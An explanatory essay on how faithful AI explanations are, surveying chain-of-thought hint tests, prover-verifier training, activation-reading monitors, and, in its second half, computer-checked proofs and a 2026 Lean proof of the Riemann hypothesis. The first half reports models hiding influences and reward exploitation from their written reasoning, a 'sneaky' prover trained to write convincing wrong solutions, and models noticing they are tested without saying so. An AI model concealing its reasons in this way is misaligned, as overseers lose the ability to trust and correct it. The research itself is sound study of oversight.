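People had to build explanations for older AI systems, for example by translating rules into English, as MYCIN's developers did, or by fitting a simpler formula, as LIME does. A language model will write reasons for any output, even a wrong one, on request. Since chatbots built on these models came into wide use at the end of 2022, explanations have almost always been available, but it is difficult to find out whether they are true.

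Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model. The model refuses the applicant with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments, and writes that missed payments suggest a high risk of default. It could have written the same sentence if the refusal had depended on the applicant's postcode, because nothing forces a language model's reasons to agree with its calculation. XPLAIN's justifications had to agree with its program because it derived both from the same medical facts.

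### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, mostly words or parts of words. It calculates each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore help produce it. If the model writes "35 − 20 = 15" before deciding on the loan, the 15 is already in the text when the model compares it with 20. An explanation requested after the answer cannot have helped produce it. Such an explanation may still be accurate, but the model writes it with the answer already in the text, and many different arguments lead to "refuse".

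Even reasoning written before the answer may have no effect on it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the written reasoning substantially more in some tasks than in others. If the lender's model still refuses the applicant after someone changes the 15 to 25, either it has corrected the mistake or the written sum had no influence on the decision.

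For some tasks, Qing Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model write a small program, which ordinary software then ran. The program's steps are certain to be the ones that produced the answer. But readers still don't know why the model wrote that program, and many questions can't be written as code.

### Testing whether the reasoning mentions a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness plants an influence that researchers know about and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added cues to their questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young used much the same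 procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

A model might answer C without the hint and B with it, and support B with a paragraph of chemistry that never mentions the professor. The explanation omits the hint's influence, which readers cannot infer from background knowledge, so they cannot tell that the model would otherwise have argued for C.

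Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with different hints and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The table gives the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

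| What the hint told the model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then by three other models |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
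| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor's suggestion. The keyword search accepted any mention of an expert's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" and then arrives at B would pass the keyword search but might fail the stricter test.

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by the stricter standard. Model size was a poor predictor of these rates. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest models, ranked seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young describes the ranking as stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues had found, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging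 them was looser. These percentages are therefore poor measures of how faithful a model is in general, but they do show that even recent models often leave out something that changed their answer.

Some of the apparent failures may not be failures. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model could have switched answers for an unrelated reason. Other researchers have argued that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. What a model leaves out also seems to depend on the kind of hint. When Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Leaving out a helpful hint gives readers a false idea of how well the model can solve such puzzles alone, even if the answer is correct.

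Users who read only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

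### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Few users plant hints in their questions, so a test that relies on them might exaggerate the problem of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with nothing added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to make each answer look sensible. For instance, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

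A more general method is to start from a surprising answer and search for its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that does this by editing the user's request and running the model again. In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

Here random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that it lay between 2 and 9, and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The names had misled the model, since it got the range wrong in only 1 of 30 attempts when the software renamed the two inputs *a* and *b* and left the arithmetic unchanged.

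This kind of evidence is stronger than a written explanation because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the result. Each investigation costs only one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of the software's overall explanations probably contain errors or miss an important cause. In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

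### Training a model to write solutions people can check

A chain of thought can be faithful and still impossible to follow, and training can cause this. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

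To fix this, the researchers trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would rate as correct. In its "helpful" role these solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it would learn to catch mistakes the previous one had missed.

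The prover's reward depended mainly on how convincing a solution was. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score from the score of each solution:

V′ = V − average V

If V′ was zero or less, the prover received −1. Otherwise it received V′ for a solution that suited its role (correct if helpful, wrong if sneaky) and −V′ for one that did not. Here is how this works for four solutions with invented scores, which average 0.5:

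| Solution | Verifier's score V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct and convincing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a point for the third solution even though that solution is correct. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

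After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. By then the prover was substantially more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suspect it could be smaller than the loss they measured, because in their experiment the same text had to serve both as the model's working and as an explanation for the reader. A second model could rewrite the working for people, perhaps with little or no loss of accuracy. The rewritten version would be a post-hoc explanation, which could help someone check the answer but might not show how the model had found it.

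Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A developer who wants text that people can follow therefore has to choose a verifier that is a suitable stand-in for those readers, and nobody has shown that one verifier would suit both a mathematician and a schoolchild.

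The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle over time. In one late example, it translated a word problem into the wrong equation, so someone who checked only the algebra after that point would find no error. People also became worse at spotting these mistakes, although that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

In another version of the experiment, the prover was trained only to convince the verifier. In each round, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, and there was no good evidence that its solutions became easier for people to judge. All these results come from easy mathematics with known answers, so they may not extend to subjects where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong.

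### Long chains and skipped steps

The reasoning of newer models can be very long. For the models Young tested, the median length of the reasoning on a multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so most people would need over ten minutes to read the longer chains of reasoning.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes several measures of how efficiently a chain conveys its reasoning. One is simply its length. Another counts the times it changes direction or takes back an earlier step. A third measures repetition, by comparing each step *sᵢ* with every earlier step *sⱼ* and recording the greatest similarity in meaning:

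redundancy(sᵢ) = max sim(sᵢ, sⱼ), for j < i

A step that only rewords an earlier one scores close to 1, and removing it would save the reader time without losing anything. But leaving out a step the reader needs also shortens the chain, and this counts as an improvement if length is the only measure. Researchers therefore also have to test whether people can follow the shortened chain.

Deciding which steps to keep when shortening a chain of thought is difficult because the important ones do not stand out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared how important the steps appeared with how much they had actually influenced the answer. The influential steps could be identified from the text reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was correct. Someone who shortened a correct solution by keeping the steps that looked important could easily drop the ones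 that had led to the answer.

The most capable models may also write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model can skip a step and still reach the answer, its written reasoning may be short and contain only true statements, yet not show the reader how the model got from one to the next.

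### How readers respond

Readers tend to take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), reports that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also worse than the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

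These results suggest that the model has useful information about its own uncertainty that its usual explanations do not convey. Mark Steyvers, who led the work, says developers can train models to write explanations that help people judge how uncertain an answer is. The lender's model could write "probably refuse, but the income figure is close to the limit". This would help a reader decide whether to check the case, though it would not make the stated reasons more faithful.

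*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to rely on a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, however, physicians who saw a citation were much less likely to resist wrong advice. A source can help only if it is relevant and the reader looks at it, which may partly explain the difference. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* warns that broken or worthless links would presumably not help.

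Visible contradictions in an explanation also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. They helped less when the answer was correct, since a correct answer can come with a muddled explanation. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, much as people noticed when a path through a maze crossed a wall. But if a model contradicts itself less often, readers get fewer warnings, and the model may still be wrong. The sneaky prover's later solutions, for example, were sound except for a single mistake.

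### Predicting a model from its own explanation

An explanation that is unfaithful in some respects may still help people predict the model's behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

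The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, is a gain of 33%, because it covers 10 of the 30 points still available. All 18 models wrote explanations that helped on average. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

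Any sensible argument for the answer might have produced such a result, so it does not show that a model knows its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the gain from the original and replacement explanations, averaged over three models per family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
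|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, which suggests that it contained some information the other model lacked. But the other model's explanation still provided around nine-tenths of the gain, perhaps because models that agree on an answer often use similar criteria.

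Despite the average gains, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had accepted its stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again. Moral dilemmas of this kind had the lowest average gain of any subject, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

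In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked both people and language models to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, whether or not those answers were correct. They made the questions by slightly changing existing ones, for instance from whether all birds fly to whether some birds do. The model's explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models.

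A chain of thought may help a model find its answer, but it was no better than an explanation written afterwards for predicting what the model would answer next. With a weaker language model as the judge, accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with a chain of thought and 31.5 with a later explanation. With a stronger judge, the increases were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The gains also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, so the figures are hard to compare with those of Mayne and colleagues.

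These results are more encouraging than those of the hint tests, but do not contradict them. A model can describe fairly well the criteria it normally uses for diabetes and still omit that it followed a professor's suggestion in this case. The prediction tests changed the details of the case, so they could not reveal influences from outside it.

### Translating internal activity into words

If the written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can try to read the model's internal state directly. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how researchers at Anthropic built it from two modified copies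 of the model:

activation → description in English → reconstructed activation

One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that leaves out too much makes this impossible, so the first copy learns to include the information required for the reconstruction.

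The method helped the researchers examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated the model had registered that it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports such descriptions for 26% of the problems in a standard programming test. The researchers had to check their case studies with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. For example, a description that mentioned a car loan instead of a mortgage might still lead to nearly the right numbers.

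Another difficulty comes from how the training begins. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that developers first train the describing copy on summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A description can therefore sound informative while mostly repeating what a reader could learn from the text.

The description also depends on which layer the autoencoder reads. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models that each had a secret word, such as "moon" or "snow". An autoencoder trained on the 24th layer revealed several of these words more reliably when it read an earlier layer. A version that read 28 layers at once was better at finding information from early layers. Someone who saw only the description of a single layer would not know what the others contained.

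Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these descriptions explain a model's behaviour. They gave a second model a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the request would change the first model's behaviour. The second model predicted no better with a natural language autoencoder than from the conversation alone, and two other tools for reading activations did not help either. The result was the same for all three models used as predictors.

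The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour it affected. But of the edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% had descriptions stating that one caused the other. The predicting model had to infer the connection. In the Gemma example, an equivalent description would show that the model had registered the names "max" and "min" and the range 2 to 9, but not that the names had caused the mistake.

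The same tools had done well in earlier tests that involved finding a behaviour researchers had trained into a model and hidden. Knowing that a secret word or goal is present may be enough for that task, but predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing how the model uses it. Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of request they had not seen in training. Training them to write explanations in their own words had mixed results.

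On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text seemed workable. Anthropic had already built monitors on such tools to watch its models in operation, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

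Using the descriptions as a training target could make them less reliable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that a model rewarded for harmless-looking descriptions might learn to produce internal activity that satisfies the reader. Kirchner and colleagues had similarly warned that training a chain of thought to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions. Developers who want to use either kind of text to learn what a model is doing therefore have a reason not to reward the model for how that text reads.

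## Computer-checked proofs and human understanding, 1976–2026

A language model's explanation can be easy to read and still leave out what produced the answer. A computer-checked proof leaves nothing out, and a program has checked every step, but it may be far too long for anyone to follow. Oregon State's search tree was also complete and unreadable, but it showed only what a program had considered, whereas a proof establishes that its conclusion is true. Mathematicians have argued since 1976 about what they gain from proofs that nobody can read, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis became an extreme case.

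### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976, after 124 years of attempts. They argued by contradiction that if some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that every arrangement on the list is "reducible", which means that a four-colouring of some smaller map can always be turned into one for the map that contains the arrangement. The smallest map needing five colours therefore could not contain any arrangement on the list, yet it would have to contain one, so no such map exists.

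According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, people could verify by hand that the list was complete, but checking that each arrangement was reducible was too much work. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) puts the number of arrangements at 1,834. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 3,000 hours to check a single large one by hand. At that rate, a mathematician could check about 27 large arrangements in a working life of 80,000 hours.

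The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematics had become an empirical subject, because accepting the proof of the four color theorem meant trusting an experiment, the running of a program. Georges Gonthier later answered much of that worry with a version that a proof checker verified in full, but this did not settle the complaint that the proof gave people too little understanding. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people who knew it was true still wanted to understand the proof. Someone who worked through all 1,834 calculations would know that every arrangement is reducible without learning any common reason why.

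*Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős, who would have been "much happier" with a computer-free proof but accepted the computer-assisted one because "beggars cannot be choosers".

### What a proof checker verifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking proofs this way. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

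An ordinary written proof is full of omitted steps. A textbook might show that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing "2m + 2n = 2(m + n)" and nothing else. A formal proof has to contain the rest:

1. *a* and *b* are even, so *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n* (definition of "even").
2. *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* (substitution).
3. 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) (distributive law).
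4. *m* + *n* is a whole number, so *a* + *b* is even (definition of "even" again).

Users can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, instead of proving everything from scratch. Even so, formal proofs used to take people years to write. Formalising the Kepler conjecture, Hales's theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

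### What people still have to judge

Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but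 the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily misunderstand what had been checked.

Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it.

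### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to the other complex numbers, except 1. The hypothesis is that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

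On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper, but the statement it proved was short and familiar. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the statement for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so nobody could have changed it to fit the proof.

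The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using several checkers guarded against a fault in any one of them, a reasonable precaution because a bug had been found in Lean's kernel earlier that year.

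Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary. Reading the Lean code full-time, at ten seconds a line, would take about 24 years.

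Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo wrote the draft for people to read, but this did not guarantee that its steps were right.

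### Making the proof shorter

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof in two editions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact edition passed every check, and offers a draft guide for human readers. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives an even shorter derivation.

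| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Sernau and colleagues, "readable" edition | 300,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact edition | 76,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's draft, 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Holtz, 2 December | A short derivation | The central arithmetic bound |

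At ten seconds a line, the compact edition would take a little over five weeks to read, so length alone no longer prevents a person from reading it. But the edition meant for readers is about four times as long. Shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it easier to follow, as researchers also found with chains of thought.

Both accounts written in ordinary mathematics have gaps. Rubinstein's draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. Holtz states in the abstract that the arithmetic bound is "not" derived. Omissions like these are the least harmful kind because readers know exactly where they are, whereas an applicant who reads "refused because of two missed payments" isn't told where that explanation omits steps.

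The main idea of the new proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used around 1970 to reprove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. He limited the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each of them. A function of limited complexity has only so many zeros, counting repeats, so the curve cannot have too many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros, so the new proof builds a substitute from a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another.

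A number theorist could understand this sketch in a minute and perhaps see where else to try the idea, but nobody could use it to check the proof. The sketch is useful because it leaves out nearly all the steps in the 17 million lines.

Mathematicians have so far mostly described what the proof draws on and reported little that they can do with it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. On a first look, it seemed to use the full power of two large areas of modern mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Experts have started this work, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes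 a talk in Cambridge that packed the lecture theatre. All of this happened within about two weeks of the release, so it is far too early to conclude that people cannot understand the proof.

A readable account may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it. In the terms used for AI explanations, the written proof was not faithful to the Lean proof. The written proof might still be good, but the computer's check would not be evidence of that.

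### Problems as a proxy for understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could teach them to students. The medallists fear that AI will produce a flood of "true" or "false" verdicts without new ideas or the discussion that makes them teachable.

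The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* why the proxy used to work. Nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping ideas that made the theorem true. AI has broken that link. They add that the opposite failure, insight without a complete proof, is just as serious, and they cite Thurston's own work as an example. In 1993 two critics complained that Thurston had announced a major theorem in geometry with so incomplete a proof that it became a roadblock for others. Readers of Alpöge's code, by contrast, have the steps but lack the insight.

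*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but not the ideas about modularity that made the real proof important to number theory. The paper is persuasive about what matters in a proof, but it probably underrates what people can learn from an opaque one. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after its release. A huge formal proof is also not a problem when the explanation already exists. *FLT* (2026), from the Xena Project, notes that Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed a human exposition from 1995.

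None of these essays measures understanding, and a mathematician's feeling of insight may be no more reliable than anyone else's. But mathematics has a demanding practical test of understanding, which is whether people can use the ideas to prove something new. Mathematicians have done this many times with modularity, but they have had little opportunity to try it with the ideas in the Riemann proof.

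### When certainty is enough

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects much of the medallists' complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, so he thinks machine-made proofs simply give them more to build on. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Hales, too, cares most that the mathematics supporting science is reliable. London made a similar case for medicines that work for unknown reasons.

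For many purposes, people can rely on a computer-checked proof without understanding it. One way to test whether a number *n* is prime is to run a quick check with every whole number from 2 up to 2(ln *n*)², which takes about 106,000 checks for a 100-digit number. The test was certain to give the right answer only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held for certain functions, and Alpöge's code also proves that it does. A programmer can now use the test with confidence without reading the proof.

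The programmer does have to understand what the theorem states. Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians can state the hypothesis exactly. Nobody can state "this applicant was treated fairly" or "this patient should go home" that exactly, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had goals of this kind in mind when they argued for explanations.

### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the paper. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the organisers worried about speakers who could not answer basic questions.

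STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with a human author visible on screen. The talk should cover why the problem matters, the key ideas and the main difficulties. The paper has to be complete by itself, so the talk may not supply a proof missing from it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

This arrangement separates the justification from the explanation. The paper must contain every step, and the author must choose a few to talk about. Choosing well is some evidence of understanding, since someone who cannot tell the key idea from the routine work will struggle to pick the right material for a 20-minute talk. But authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organise the talk, and someone could memorise it without understanding it. Because the talk is recorded, reviewers also cannot ask what would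 happen if one assumption changed. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, so half an hour of questions for each would take 600 to 800 hours.
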